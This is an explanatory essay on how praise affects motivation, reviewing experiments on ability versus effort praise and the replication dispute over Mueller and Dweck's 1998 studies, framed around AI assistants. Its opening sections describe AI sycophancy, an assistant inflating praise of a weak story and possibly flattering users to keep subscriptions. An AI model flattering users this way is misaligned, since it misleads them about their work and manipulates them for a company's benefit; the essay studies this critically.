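# When AI encouragement undermines motivation or becomes manipulation

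## The meaning of praise, encouragement and motivation

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini often praise and encourage their users. Before the 1970s, psychologists studied reward and praise mostly as ways to make a behaviour more frequent. In the early 1970s they began to test how these affect a person's own interest in a task, and they have found that both can strengthen or weaken it. Suppose someone new to writing fiction finishes a short story and pastes it into an assistant. The story is weak because a coincidence settles the plot and the two main characters sound alike. The assistant replies that the story is remarkable and that the writer is a natural.

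That reply could do harm in at least four ways. The writer may wrongly attribute the story's success to a gift, which the first rejection letter will then seem to disprove. The writer may come to work for approval and lose interest in writing when no compliment follows. The writer may learn nothing about the story's quality if the assistant would have sent much the same reply to a good story. The praise may also influence the writer for someone else's benefit, for instance if the company behind the assistant has noticed that flattered users renew their subscriptions.

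These harms can occur separately. Deserved praise for a good story can still lead someone to write for the compliment. An empty compliment may leave a writer's motivation intact, or even raise it, while the writer keeps making the same mistakes. A company could keep users attached with accurate praise. Evidence for one harm is therefore not evidence for the others. For example, an experiment on whether praised people keep working at a puzzle does not show whether they know how good they are at it.

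### Praise and the terms around it

Praise is a positive evaluation of a person's attributes, performance or product, such as "Your dialogue is sharp". *The Effects of Praise on Children's Intrinsic Motivation* (Henderlong and Lepper, 2002) uses a similar definition, but adds that the person giving the praise takes the standard behind it for granted. It distinguishes praise from neutral feedback such as "You scored 90%". Praise can concern the person ("you are a natural"), the process ("you tried three different openings") or the outcome ("that is a strong ending"), and many experiments have compared the effects of person praise and process praise.

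Encouragement is any message meant to keep someone going. It doesn't have to include praise. For example, "Start the next story while this one is fresh" encourages a writer without evaluating anything. Henderlong and Lepper used the word more narrowly, for messages about the future that often follow a poor performance, such as "You can do it!" Under either definition, the assistant could drop the word "remarkable" and still encourage the writer.

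Validation means telling someone that their feelings or views are understandable or right, without evaluating their work, as in "Most people feel exposed when they show a first story." *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) varied how strongly an AI's responses validated the user and found that moderate validation made the AI seem warmer, more trustworthy and more competent. Too little may come across as cold, and too much may make the AI look biased or uncritical. The researchers created the responses for the experiment, so the result may not apply to everything assistants say in ordinary use.

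Agreement is adopting the user's position, as when the writer thinks the story had to be in the first person and the assistant concurs. An assistant can praise without agreeing, for example by arguing for a different narrator while still calling the story remarkable. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026), a study of language models (the systems behind AI assistants), also distinguishes agreement, which is whether the model takes up a position, from praise, which is how highly it rates the position, the contribution or the author. Most of the excessive praise in that study was outcome praise, which exaggerates the quality of what the user has made.

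Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with, validate or flatter users more than is warranted. Because it is a tendency, a single kind word about a weak story is little evidence of it, and it is much better evidence if an assistant rates the same story higher whenever the user claims to have written it.

In several of the dictionary definitions collected in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), a sycophant flatters powerful people to get something from them. Du, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Without Understanding*, leave this motive out when they define sycophancy in AI. On their account, a language model has no ambitions, and its flattery comes from training data, training objectives and design choices. This shifts the question of who gains from the flattery from the model to the company that builds it.

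Du and colleagues also sort sycophancy by what the system goes along with, which can be a factual claim, a judgment or a feeling. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) adopts the same division. Researchers have not agreed on how to measure sycophancy. According to *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), different groups have measured it as agreeing with false statements, endorsing what users did in personal conflicts, supporting their political views, or failing to question how they framed a request for advice. None of these measures requires the AI to praise anything, so a result about "sycophancy" may not apply to the example of the writer and the remarkable story.

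### Intrinsic motivation and how psychologists measure it

Intrinsic motivation is doing something because it is interesting or enjoyable in itself. Extrinsic motivation is doing it for a separate outcome, such as money, a grade or approval. Motivation can differ in kind even when the amount is the same. Ryan and Deci (2000), in *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivations*, give the example of a student who might work equally hard at homework out of curiosity or to win a teacher's approval.

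Extrinsic motives also differ from one another. A student who does her homework because she values the career it leads to has an extrinsic motive, but she has chosen it, and Ryan and Deci distinguish it sharply from working out of fear of punishment. Between the two they place working to avoid guilt or maintain self-esteem, a motive that comes from inside a person but still feels like pressure. Telling someone they are a natural could easily give them this motive.

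Psychologists mostly measure intrinsic motivation in two ways. For the free-choice measure, participants first work on a task, such as a puzzle, under some condition (with or without a reward, for example). The experimenter then says this part is over and leaves them alone with the puzzle and other things to do, often magazines. The longer they spend on the puzzle with no reward or approval on offer, the more intrinsically motivated the experimenter takes them to be. For the self-report measure, participants rate how interesting and enjoyable they found the task.

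How long people persist at a task often does not match how much they enjoy it. Vansteenkiste and Deci (2003), in *Competitively Contingent Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation*, give two reasons. People sometimes persist without enjoyment because they did badly and want to prove their worth. Their need to feel competent remains during the free-choice period, even if the experimenter has already taken away a cash reward. People can also enjoy a task more because a reward showed them they were good at it, but not return to it because they had come to feel that they were doing it for the reward.

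Their own experiment shows both patterns. Eighty undergraduates worked on a three-dimensional puzzle, most of them competing for $3 against a fictitious opponent. The experimenter told some of the losers that they had still beaten 70% of earlier participants, and gave other losers the same news plus $3 for the achievement. The two groups reported similar enjoyment, but the paid group showed less intrinsic motivation in the free-choice period. Vansteenkiste and Deci counted time on new puzzles as a sign of interest and time on the old ones as a sign of wanting to put a failure right. People who had lost spent more time on the old puzzles than people who had won or never competed.

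The same ambiguity affects any attempt to judge an AI assistant by its users' behaviour. If the writer produces five more stories, it may be because they like fiction or because they need to earn the word "remarkable" again, and counting the stories will not show which.

Much of the evidence is reported as an effect size, d, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. In the figures below, a minus sign means the group that got the reward or feedback scored lower than the comparison group.

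In *When Do Extrinsic Rewards Undermine Intrinsic Motivation?*, Lehtivuori (2023) pooled 142 randomised laboratory experiments and analysed free-choice behaviour and self-reported interest separately. Rewards for doing well lowered free-choice behaviour (d = –0.24) but slightly raised self-reported interest (d = 0.11), so whether such a reward looks harmful depends on the measure. Positive feedback raised both free-choice behaviour (d = 0.33) and self-reported interest (d = 0.26).

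That result is fairly encouraging for praise, with one reservation. Feedback in these experiments often includes real or apparent information about competence, such as "you did better than the average student". Henderlong and Lepper asked whether praise itself has any benefit in such cases or whether the benefit comes entirely from the information. Calling a weak story "remarkable" gives the writer no accurate information about their competence.

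### Henderlong and Lepper's account of when praise helps

In their review, Henderlong and Lepper argued against the view, common among behaviourists, that praise is a kind of reinforcement. A reinforcer by definition makes the behaviour it follows more frequent, so anyone who defines praise this way can explain its failure only by saying it was given badly. Henderlong and Lepper instead examined the studies from about 1970 to 2001 to ask under what conditions praise helps. They did not pool the results statistically, so they offer a framework for sorting findings but no estimate of how large each influence is.

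Sincerity comes first in their account, because someone who dismisses a compliment gets nothing else from it. They suspected that people are more likely to dismiss gushing or very general praise. For example, a child who hears "You're such an angel!" may remember stealing cookies. But they admitted that hardly anyone had tested this directly, and noted that even adults have trouble spotting insincere flattery aimed at them.

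If praise is believable, its effect depends on the cause of success it implies, which can differ from the cause it states. In a 1986 experiment by Wulf-Uwe Meyer and colleagues, two adults took a test of ability and then solved a task correctly. Confederates playing teachers praised one of them warmly and told the other only that the answers were right. The praised participants tended to conclude that they had done badly on the ability test, presumably because the teachers seemed surprised by their success. Henderlong and Lepper thought the set-up artificial, since two people rarely perform identically and get different reactions in front of each other. The experiment still shows that praise can imply a low opinion of someone's ability, and "remarkable, for a first story" might have the same effect.

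Autonomy is the sense of acting for one's own reasons. "You did very well on that one" reports a success, but adding "just as you should" makes it a demand. A person who hears enough demands may conclude that they were doing the activity for whoever made them. Praise can also raise or lower a person's sense of competence, and Henderlong and Lepper worried about praise that does this by comparing the person with others. Such praise works while the person is ahead, but they expected it to leave children badly prepared for meeting someone better. At the time, nobody had tested this properly.

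Praise also sets a standard. A child who hears "I like the way you are sorting by shape" learns what doing well means. In one study, children who got descriptive praise like this performed better than children who heard only "Great!" or nothing. Extravagant praise sets a standard that may be hard to meet again. Praise can also make performance worse. When experimenters praised undergraduates in the middle of a driving game, the students then scored below their own average, perhaps because the praise made them self-conscious. The study did not measure their later interest in the game.

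Almost all of this research came from the United States, which limits how far it applies to other cultures. When researchers repeated Meyer's procedure with Chinese students, older students who read about imaginary pupils still judged the unpraised pupil to be more able. After a real mathematics test, however, older students saw no difference in ability between classmates who had been praised and those who had not, and students who received praise rated their own ability highly. Henderlong and Lepper connected this with a belief, more common in China and Japan, that effort and ability are linked.

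Henderlong, now publishing as Jennifer Henderlong Corpus, revisited the framework with a colleague in *The Effects of Praise on Children's Intrinsic Motivation Revisited* (Corpus and Good, 2020). They concluded that its main conditions still organised the evidence well. They reported that later work had supported the concern about comparison, showing that telling children they have beaten their classmates harms their intrinsic motivation in the long run. They also put more weight on accuracy. In one study, children who thought their parents' praise overstated or understated their performance tended to be more depressed and to do worse at school.

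### From praised children to adults who use software

Most of this older evidence concerns children praised by a parent, teacher or experimenter. Applying it to adults praised by software is an inference that needs testing. Age alone can change the result. Henderlong and Lepper cite a 1999 meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies) in which verbal rewards increased free-choice behaviour among college students but not among children. Children under about seven also tend to take praise literally, and only start to suspect that a compliment implies low ability when they are older. Adults may therefore be more likely to draw that conclusion than the children in many of the studies.

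The source of the praise matters too. Henderlong and Lepper expected the same sentence to help when it comes from a trusted teacher and to feel manipulative in a bad relationship. It is unclear which of these an AI assistant resembles, or whether sincerity works the same way with software. Du and colleagues cite studies in which flattery from a computer improved people's mood and their ratings of the computer, even when they recognised that the flattery was insincere or inaccurate. The writer may therefore be pleased to be called "remarkable" even while knowing that the assistant uses the word freely.

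## How praise for ability and praise for effort differ in their effects

When the assistant calls the writer a natural, it attributes the story's supposed success to talent. It could have credited the work that went into the third draft instead. In the 1990s the psychologist Carol Dweck and her colleagues proposed that this choice matters most later, when the person fails at something.

### From a compliment to a reaction to failure

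Mueller and Dweck (1998), in *Praise for Intelligence Can Undermine Children's Motivation and Performance*, explained how praising children's intelligence might discourage them. A child who is told "you must be smart" after a success learns that results measure intelligence, and so concludes from a later failure that they are not so smart after all. Since intelligence seems hard to change, the child sees little point in going on, so they enjoy the task less, want to stop sooner and do worse on the next attempt. A child who is told "you must have worked hard" can put the same failure down to too little effort, which they can do something about.

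Mueller and Dweck expected praise to change children's goals as well as their explanations of why something happened, which psychologists call attributions. A child who thinks results measure intelligence will want to keep looking intelligent, which they called a performance goal, and so may avoid hard problems. They expected praise for effort to encourage a learning goal, which is a wish to get better at the task even if that means making some mistakes.

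Grammar may contribute too. Corpus and Good point out that "You are good at math" describes a lasting property of the child, while "You did a good job in math" describes one occasion. A later failure contradicts only the first sentence.

On this account, the two kinds of praise should have similar effects as long as things go well. Most earlier research had looked only at success, and some of it favoured praise for ability. In a 1975 experiment, for instance, children told they had excellent ability in mathematics improved more than children told they had worked hard. Mueller and Dweck therefore made the children in their own studies fail after praising them.

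### Six experiments with fifth graders

Mueller and Dweck's six studies involved 412 American fifth graders, most of them 10 or 11 years old. In Study 1, 128 children worked one at a time on ten pattern puzzles of moderate difficulty. After four minutes the experimenter told every child "Wow, you did very well on these problems." The experimenter then gave an inflated count of correct answers and added "That's a really high score." Some children then heard "You must be smart at these problems" and others heard "You must have worked hard at these problems." A third group heard nothing more.

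Next, the children chose what kind of problems they would like to do if time remained. Three of the four options let them do well or look smart, and the fourth let them learn a lot without looking so smart. They then did a second set of puzzles, meant for seventh graders, and the experimenter told every child that they had done "a lot worse". The children rated how much they had enjoyed the problems and how much they would like to take them home, and they divided a coloured disk to show how much they thought each possible reason explained the bad result. Finally, they did a third set, as easy as the first.

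Study 3 repeated this with 88 children. The results of both were as follows.

| Measure | Ability praise | Effort praise | "High score" only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose a performance goal, Study 1 | 67% | 8% | about 50% |
| Chose a performance goal, Study 3 | 55% | 23% | 34% |
| Wish to take the problems home (1–6), Study 1 | 3.25 | 4.53 | 4.30 |
| Wish to take the problems home (1–6), Study 3 | 3.24 | 5.20 | 4.28 |
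| Enjoyment (1–6), Study 1 | 4.11 | 4.89 | 4.52 |
| Enjoyment (1–6), Study 3 | 3.86 | 4.99 | 4.49 |
| Change in problems solved, first to third set, Study 1 | –0.92 | +1.21 | +0.13 |
| Change in problems solved, first to third set, Study 3 | –0.37 | +1.23 | +0.34 |

The change in scores is the most surprising result, because all the children had had more practice by the third set. In Study 1, the gap between the ability and effort groups was 2.13 problems out of ten, or about 1.3 standard deviations, which is a large effect for one sentence of praise. These effects did not depend on how well a child had actually done on the first set.

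The children's explanations also fitted the theory. In Study 1, the effort group gave about 12 of the disk's 36 segments to "I didn't work hard enough", and the ability group gave about 5. However, the children who had heard only their high score gave it between 10 and 11, nearly as many as the effort group.

Study 3 added two tests. After the failure, each child chose to read either a folder with other children's average scores or one with new strategies for solving the puzzles. In the ability group 86% chose the scores, compared with 23% of the effort group. The children also wrote a description of the puzzles for an unknown child in another state and included their own score. In the ability group 38% misreported their score, always upwards, compared with 13% of the effort group and 14% of the remaining group. Each group had only about 30 children, so these percentages represent 11 children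 in the ability group and 4 in each of the other two.

The other studies mostly ruled out rival explanations, such as the possibility that children told they were smart expected more of themselves and so were more disappointed when they failed. In Studies 2 and 4, with 51 children each, Mueller and Dweck took their measurements before any failure and found no differences in expectations, enjoyment or the wish to continue. The groups' goals again differed greatly in Study 2, where 69% of the ability group chose performance goals, against 12% of the effort group. In Study 4 their choices did not differ reliably, but the ability group agreed more that intelligence is fixed, a belief central to the later dispute over growth mindset.

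In Study 5, a second experimenter who didn't know about the earlier success or praise told 46 children that they had done poorly. Children praised for ability still did worse afterward than those praised for effort, although the difference was reliable only when Mueller and Dweck compared those two groups directly. Fear of disappointing the person who had called them smart therefore probably wasn't the whole explanation. In Study 6, 48 children got a different kind of puzzle for the failure and the final set. The effort group solved an average of 6.8 of the final problems and the ability group 4.4, so the children had not just concluded that the first kind of puzzle tested intelligence.

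The six studies are fairly consistent, but they measured "persistence" only by asking children to rate how much they wanted to take the problems home, not by recording how long they kept working. The third group also received praise, because "That's a really high score" praises the outcome. Ability praise led to lower persistence ratings than this outcome praise in Studies 1, 3 and 5, while effort praise led to higher ratings only in Study 3. The experiments therefore provide stronger evidence against telling children they are smart than for telling them they worked hard.

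Mueller and Dweck wondered whether praising effort by saying "You must be a hard worker" would turn effort into another trait that failure could disprove, and whether children would feel more let down if they had worked hard and still failed.

### Younger children and praise for the result

In *Person Versus Process Praise and Criticism*, Kamins and Dweck (1999) tested the idea on kindergartners aged five and six. Each child acted out stories with a doll that represented them. The doll did small jobs for a teacher, such as putting away blocks, and the experimenter spoke the teacher's lines.

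The first study looked at how 67 children responded to criticism. In four stories the child's doll made a mistake and the teacher responded with "I'm very disappointed in you", "That's not the right way to do it", or "Maybe you could think of another way to do it." In a fifth story the doll built a Lego house and forgot the windows, and the teacher only pointed this out. Children who had heard the teacher's disappointment rated the house 2.2 on a scale from 0 to 5, compared with 3.8 among those who had heard the suggestion. The first group was also less likely to say they would fix it. Kamins and Dweck admitted that this was weak evidence, because disappointment in a child is harsher than a suggestion.

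Their second study tested praise with 64 children. After each of four successes, the teacher praised the person ("I'm very proud of you", "You're a good girl" or "You're really good at this"), the outcome ("That's the right way to do it") or the process ("You must have tried really hard" or "You found a good way to do it", followed by a question about other ways). Ratings taken during the successes were high and did not differ across the three types of praise. Two stories with mistakes followed, and then the house with no windows.

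Children who had received person praise now rated the house 2.0, compared with 3.3 after outcome praise and 3.5 after process praise. They were also more likely to say the episode made them feel not smart, not nice or not good. Kamins and Dweck took this as a sign of contingent self-worth, the sense that one is worthwhile only when one succeeds. When asked how the story would continue, some children in the person-praise group said "I'd be punished", whereas children in the process-praise group more often described putting the windows in.

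Outcome praise worked about as well as process praise for the children's ratings of the house and of themselves. On mood and persistence, its results fell between those of person and process praise and did not differ reliably from either. But when asked whether a child who gets schoolwork wrong is bad, and whether a badly behaved child will always be that way, the outcome group answered much like the person group. Only 12 children heard outcome praise, and Kamins and Dweck drew no firm conclusion about it.

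People often praise a success without attributing it to a cause such as ability or effort. *High fives motivate* (Morris and Zentall, 2014) cites a finding that exclamations such as "Wow!" made up 66% of the praise parents gave toddlers during play. In their own study, Morris and Zentall had 95 kindergartners imagine drawing pictures for a teacher, who responded with "You are a good drawer", "You did a good job drawing", "Yea", a thumbs up or a high five. The children then imagined two drawings with mistakes, such as a cat without ears.

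The children who had heard "You are a good drawer" gave persistent answers to 43% of the questions about what they would do next, compared with 85% to 92% in the other four groups. Eye tracking showed that the "good drawer" group also looked more often at the missing parts of the pictures. "Yea" did as well as "You did a good job drawing", and the two gestures left children with the best opinion of themselves and their drawings. When the researchers asked 32 of the children what the gestures and "Yea" meant, the children usually said "good job", "good" or that the teacher was happy, and none mentioned a talent.

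Morris and Zentall concluded that children interpret vague praise as praise for effort. But the sentence they used as effort praise, "You did a good job drawing," doesn't mention effort and is closer to outcome praise, which weakens their interpretation. A simpler explanation is that almost any friendly response will do for children of this age if it doesn't label them. Other researchers use the word "process" just as loosely. Parenting Science's *Praise and intelligence* describes an experiment in which "Wow, you did a great job!" counted as process praise. Children who lost a competitive game felt sharply more shame if they had earlier received person praise, but not if they had received this process praise.

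Rules based on this research are sometimes stricter than the evidence supports. *Improving Automated Feedback Systems for Tutor Training in Low-Resource Scenarios* (2025) describes a lesson in which trainee tutors must praise effort and cannot earn full credit for "great job" with no reason attached. Such a rule may be justified, since a specific comment gives the student more information, but Morris and Zentall's results do not suggest that vague praise is worse for persistence.

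### Comparisons with no praise

An experiment that compares only ability praise with effort praise cannot show whether either is better than no praise. Suppose children rate their wish to continue at 3 after ability praise and at 5 after effort praise. If children who receive no praise also give a 5, ability praise did harm and effort praise had no effect. If they give a 3, effort praise helped and ability praise had no effect. If they give a 6, both kinds did harm, and the adult should have given no praise. The right advice therefore depends on how children respond without praise.

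In *The Effects of Person Versus Performance Praise on Children's Motivation*, Henderlong Corpus and Lepper (2007) made this criticism of the work by Mueller and Dweck and by Kamins and Dweck, and added a neutral group. In their first study, 93 fourth and fifth graders solved tangrams, puzzles in which seven shapes form a larger figure. As they worked, they heard praise for the person ("You must be good at puzzles!"), the product ("Nice job on that one!") or the process ("You're really thinking!"), or only a pleasant "OK". All of them then scored 90%. On a harder set that followed, the experimenter gave them 60% and said it was "not a very good score".

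Praise had no reliable effect on how much the children said they liked the puzzles, how they explained their failure or how long they played with tangrams in a five-minute free-choice period. It did affect how girls ranked a tangram set among six gifts. Girls who had received product or process praise ranked it highly (5.2 and 5.1, where 6 is the strongest preference), compared with 4.6 for girls in the neutral group and 3.6 for girls who had received person praise. Boys showed no such pattern.

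Henderlong Corpus and Lepper interpreted this as harm from person praise and benefit from product and process praise. But the only pairwise differences they report as reliable at that point were between person praise and the other two kinds. They report no reliable difference between any kind of praise and the neutral "OK". About three weeks later, the girls ranked the gifts again. The neutral group had dropped to 3.7, close to the person-praise group's 3.5, while the product and process groups stayed high. The first ranking could suggest that the groups differed mostly because person praise was harmful, and the second that they differed mostly because the other kinds helped. With only about 11 girls in each group, it would be unwise to choose between these readings.

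Age made a clearer difference. In their second study, 76 preschoolers aged four and five solved jigsaw puzzles and then failed at two impossible ones. One to three weeks later, the researchers put the puzzles in the children's regular classroom, and an observer timed the children's play with them. Children who had received any kind of praise, including person praise, were more likely to play with the puzzles than the neutral group. The researchers suggest that children this young, who tend to take praise literally, do not yet reason from "I'm good at this" to what a failure would mean. Kamins and Dweck had found person praise worse than process praise at nearly the same age, but person praise could still have been better than no praise.

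*Effects of person versus process praise on student motivation* (Haimovitz and Henderlong Corpus, 2011) is the closest test in adults. The researchers told 111 students at a small American college that the study was about the effects of music, and had them search drawings for the hidden word "Nina". The feedback was written, so it resembles a message from an AI assistant more than the spoken praise in most of these studies does. After two successes, some students read that they must have "a natural talent", others read that they must be using effective strategies and putting in effort, and others saw only their scores. All of them then learned that they had done worse than average on the third drawing.

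Students who received process praise then reported more interest and enjoyment (5.65 on a seven-point scale) than those who received person praise (5.03). Students who received no praise averaged 5.28 and did not differ reliably from either group. Process praise made students feel more competent than no praise did. But praise had no overall effect on whether students asked for more puzzles or their own marked ones, which was the closest the study came to measuring behaviour.

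The effects of praise also differed by year group. Person praise lowered motivation below the no-praise level among second- and third-year students, process praise raised it above that level among final-year students, and first-years were unaffected. Haimovitz and Henderlong Corpus offered possible reasons, such as a slump after the first year, but they had not predicted these differences, and they combined the second and third years only after seeing that both had reacted alike. Dividing the students by both praise and year left only about eleven in a typical group, so the differences could easily be due to chance.

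In *Is no praise good praise?*, Skipper and Douglas (2012) used larger groups but no real tasks. They asked 145 British schoolchildren, aged 9 to 11, to imagine themselves in three stories about success at school. Each story gave an objective result, such as five out of five, followed by person praise ("You're really good at Maths"), process praise ("You worked really hard at this") or no praise, depending on the child's group. The children then read two stories about failure. In a second experiment, 114 university students read versions about university work.

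After the first failure, the children in the person-praise group thought they had done worse, felt worse and were less keen to try again than the other two groups, with effect sizes between 0.37 and 0.49. The university students given person praise also thought they had done worse (d = 0.75) and felt worse (d = 0.51), but they were not less keen to try again. In both experiments, process praise did no better than giving only the result. Skipper and Douglas concluded that person praise is harmful and that a simple "10 out of 10" may be all a learner needs.

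The first half of that conclusion is better supported than the second. Failure to find a difference is weak evidence that there is none. Children given process praise were somewhat keener to try again than those given no praise (2.78 against 2.28 on a five-point scale), which could be chance or a modest benefit. The stories may also have hidden a benefit, because in the sample maths story every child read "You worked very hard on the problems" before the result appeared. The no-praise group had therefore already read that their success came from effort.

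By the second failure, all the differences between the groups had disappeared. Skipper and Douglas suggest that the effects of praise may be short-lived. In Kamins and Dweck's praise study, however, the differences appeared after two mistakes and a third faulty result. Those children were much younger and the stories were different, so it is unclear how many failures it takes for the effect of praise to wear off.

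How useful praise appears depends a good deal on what the comparison group gets. The comparison groups in these studies all heard "OK" or saw a good score, and people can draw encouragement from either. Skipper and Douglas mention an older study in which the adult ignored the comparison group, and praise compared favorably.

It also matters whether participants really failed. Five of the 14 experiments in these six papers used imagined situations. These were both of Kamins and Dweck's, both of Skipper and Douglas's, and Morris and Zentall's. Imagined situations spare children distress and let researchers control what happens. But a child can say that the doll will fix the house without fixing anything, and an adult may report how they think a person ought to feel. The two experiments that most directly suggest process praise adds nothing to simply being told the result both used imagined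 situations. The experiments with real puzzles and a neutral group are small, and their effects appear on some measures but not others.

### Doubts about the causal chain, and about effort

The evidence that praise affects motivation is stronger than the evidence that it does so by changing how people explain failure. Mueller and Dweck found that praise changed both how children explained failure and how they responded to it, but they compared group averages, which cannot show that the first change caused the second. Henderlong Corpus and Lepper, and later Haimovitz and Henderlong Corpus, found effects on motivation but no reliable effect on attributions. Both pairs of researchers suspected that their measures or sample sizes were the reason. Alternatively, person praise may work in another way, such as by making people worry about their worth regardless of what they think caused a failure.

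The effect of effort praise also depends on what the listener believes about effort. Many adolescents come to think that anyone who has to work hard must lack talent. Corpus and Good report that such students may hear effort praise as a consolation prize, and that it seems to work mainly for people who think effort and ability go together. In an experiment published in 1987, college students who received ability praise did better and spent longer on later puzzles than those who received effort praise or none. That experiment included no failure, so it doesn't contradict Mueller and Dweck, but it suggests that telling an adult "you worked hard" could have little effect.

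For this reason Corpus and Good prefer praise for strategy. If the assistant tells the writer that cutting the first page made the opening faster, the writer learns something they can do again, and the praise doesn't imply that they had to struggle. The experiments don't yet show how much better this is than effort praise, because most of them combined the two as process praise. Haimovitz and Henderlong Corpus, for example, praised effort after the first puzzle and strategy after the second.

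Real praise often mixes praise for the person with praise for the process. Corpus and Good describe a study in which kindergartners heard the two in different proportions, and even one part person praise to three parts process praise reduced their persistence. If the same holds for adults, an assistant that praises a writer's revisions in detail could undo some of the good by ending with "you're a natural".

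Studies outside the laboratory follow people for longer. Corpus and Good report that toddlers whose parents gave them more process praise did better at school in fourth grade, and that children whose mothers gave more person praise for daily schoolwork avoided challenges more six months later. These findings agree with the experiments, but nobody assigned the parents a way to praise. Parents who comment on how a child did something may also spend more time helping, and that alone could improve the child's schoolwork.

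## Whether the praise experiments replicate

Yue Li and Timothy Bates of the University of Edinburgh repeated Mueller and Dweck's studies with new participants to see whether the results would replicate. When they began, they knew of no published attempt by independent researchers, although the 1998 paper had more than 2,000 citations. *You can't change your basic ability, but you work at things* (Li and Bates, 2019) reported three experiments with 624 Chinese children in all. Li and Bates had subtitled an early manuscript "Three failures to replicate", but Dweck and her colleague David Yeager analysed the same data and concluded that it confirmed the 1998 result.

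### Three experiments in Harbin

The early manuscript, *Does mindset affect children's ability, school achievement, or response to challenge*, describes the procedure in full. In Study 1, Li tested 190 children aged about 10, one at a time, at a primary school in Harbin in north-east China. She followed the original closely, using the same family of pattern puzzles, the same order of steps and Chinese translations of the same sentences of praise. Li and Bates's main change was to drop the group that heard only "That's a really high score", which left 95 children in each praise group, about twice as many as in the original Study 1.

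In *You can't change your basic ability, but you work at things*, children praised for effort did slightly better on the final puzzles than children praised for intelligence (p = .049). A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if praise had no effect, and researchers usually treat anything below .05 as reliable. This is the only published result in the same direction as the original finding. The manuscript reports a gap of 0.24 standard deviations, compared with about 1.3 in 1998.

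Li and Bates found that praise had no reliable effect on any of the eight measures of motivation and attribution. The most surprising result is that the two groups' goals barely differed, since they had differed widely in Mueller and Dweck's first study.

Studies 2 and 3 involved 222 and 212 children. Li and Bates made the first puzzles harder, because most children in Study 1 had solved all of them, and added a final set as difficult as the one the children had supposedly failed. Ordinary effort praise encourages children to work and may also hint that ability can grow. Li and Bates added a third group, who were instead told that people can't change their basic ability but get difficult things done by working hard at them.

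The published article reports no reliable difference between effort praise and intelligence praise on either final set in either study. In the manuscript, however, children praised for effort did better on the easier puzzles in Study 3 than children praised for intelligence, by 0.26 standard deviations (p = .044). Children told that ability cannot change outscored the intelligence-praise group by 0.36. Li and Bates (2017) attributed such gains to motivation rather than beliefs about intelligence in their working paper *Does growth mindset improve children's IQ, educational attainment or response to setbacks*. That counts against Dweck's explanation, but an adult could still take the result as a reason to mention effort to a child.

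These studies were large enough to detect an effect like the original one but not a small one. Li and Bates calculated that each had about an 85% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations, which looks optimistic. A simple comparison of two groups of 95 has roughly a 54% chance, and with 74 in each group, as in Study 2, the chance is about 45%. Adjusting for the children's ability, as Li and Bates did, raises these chances somewhat. The manuscript's three estimates for the easier final puzzles are 0.24, 0.06 and 0.26. Their average, a little under 0.2, is about a seventh of the effect Mueller and Dweck reported.

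### The objections to these studies

Dweck and Yeager published a reply in 2019, which Progress Focused summarises in *Growth mindset debunked* (2020), a blog post that takes their side. They argue, among other things, that Studies 2 and 3 had too few children in each group, and that the natural remedy is to combine all three studies. Yeager and Dweck (2020), in *What Can Be Learned From Growth Mindset Controversies*, report that the combined data favour effort praise (p < .05). This is plausible, given the average above, and it fairly answers anyone who thinks Li and Bates showed that praise has no effect. But a p-value doesn't measure the size of an effect. The combined data support the direction of the 1998 result and still suggest that the original estimate was far too high.

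Another objection is that the children in Harbin didn't really fail. According to Progress Focused, they scored nearly 2.5 standard deviations higher on the hard puzzles than the American children had. The experimenter told them they had done poorly and solved less than half, but a child who had just solved most of the puzzles might not have believed her. This could well have weakened the effects on later performance and on how children explained the failure. It can't explain the missing effect on goals, because the children answered the question about goals before they saw the hard puzzles.

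Progress Focused also objects to the added third group, arguing that a replication should not change the original conditions. But the extra group did not change what the other two groups heard, so it mainly reduced the number of children in each. Study 1 had no third group, and its result was also small.

The post cites Bryan and colleagues (2019) for the broader worry that researchers who repeat a study may choose a design and analysis under which the original effect disappears. The two versions of Li and Bates's work give this worry some support. Between the manuscript and the published article, the p-value for Study 1 fell from .064 to .049, which favours Mueller and Dweck, while the effect in Study 3 went from p = .044 to clearly unreliable, which favours Li and Bates. Results this close to the significance threshold depend on decisions about analysis, though Li and Bates published their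 data and code so that others could check. Dweck and Yeager's combined analysis has the same weakness, since they chose it after the results were known.

Culture might also matter. If Chinese children tend to think that ability comes from effort, as Henderlong and Lepper suggested, they may be less likely to hear "You must be smart" as a judgment of a fixed trait. Li and Bates answered that earlier mindset researchers had worked with Chinese participants, and that Mueller and Dweck's effects did not depend on children's ethnicity. The second point is weak because American children of different ethnicities all attend American schools. The obvious test would be to run the same experiment in China and the United States at once, but no one has done so.

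In *The Effects of Praise for Effort versus Praise for Intelligence*, Glerum, Loyens and colleagues (2020) gave 108 Dutch vocational students the same kind of puzzles and praise, but did not find the differences in goals and performance that mindset theory predicts. The students were about 17, so their age may explain the result. If so, the 1998 findings would be a poor guide to how adults react.

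### Later experiments with real tasks

*Effects of Praise and "Easy" Feedback on Children's Persistence and Self-Evaluations* (Bennett-Pierre, Chernuta and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment conducted over Zoom with 150 American children aged 7 and 8. The researchers preregistered it, recording their hypotheses and main analyses in advance. Each child solved two online tangram puzzles and heard "You finished the puzzle!" after each one. Four of the five groups then heard something more.

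| Feedback after each success | Persistence after failure (0–1) | Self-evaluation after failure (1–6) |
|---|---|---|
| "You must be good at puzzles" | 0.59 | 4.07 |
| "You must have worked hard on that puzzle" | 0.64 | 3.78 |
| "It must have been an easy puzzle for you" | 0.56 | 3.70 |
| "It must have been easy to rotate and fit those pieces together" | 0.59 | 3.83 |
| Nothing more | 0.50 | 4.10 |

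To make the children fail, the experimenter gave them a much harder puzzle, a camel, and stopped them after two minutes. The persistence score combined six answers, such as whether the child wanted to try the camel again and whether they blamed their ability for not finishing. For self-evaluation, the children rated how much they liked the puzzles, how the puzzles made them feel and how good they thought they were at them.

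Bennett-Pierre and colleagues had predicted that process praise would beat person praise on both measures, but it did not reliably do so on either. Children who had received person praise scored slightly higher on self-evaluation. The researchers had also expected "an easy puzzle for you" to discourage children as person praise might, by implying that the same puzzle is hard for other people, but the two kinds of "easy" feedback didn't differ reliably either.

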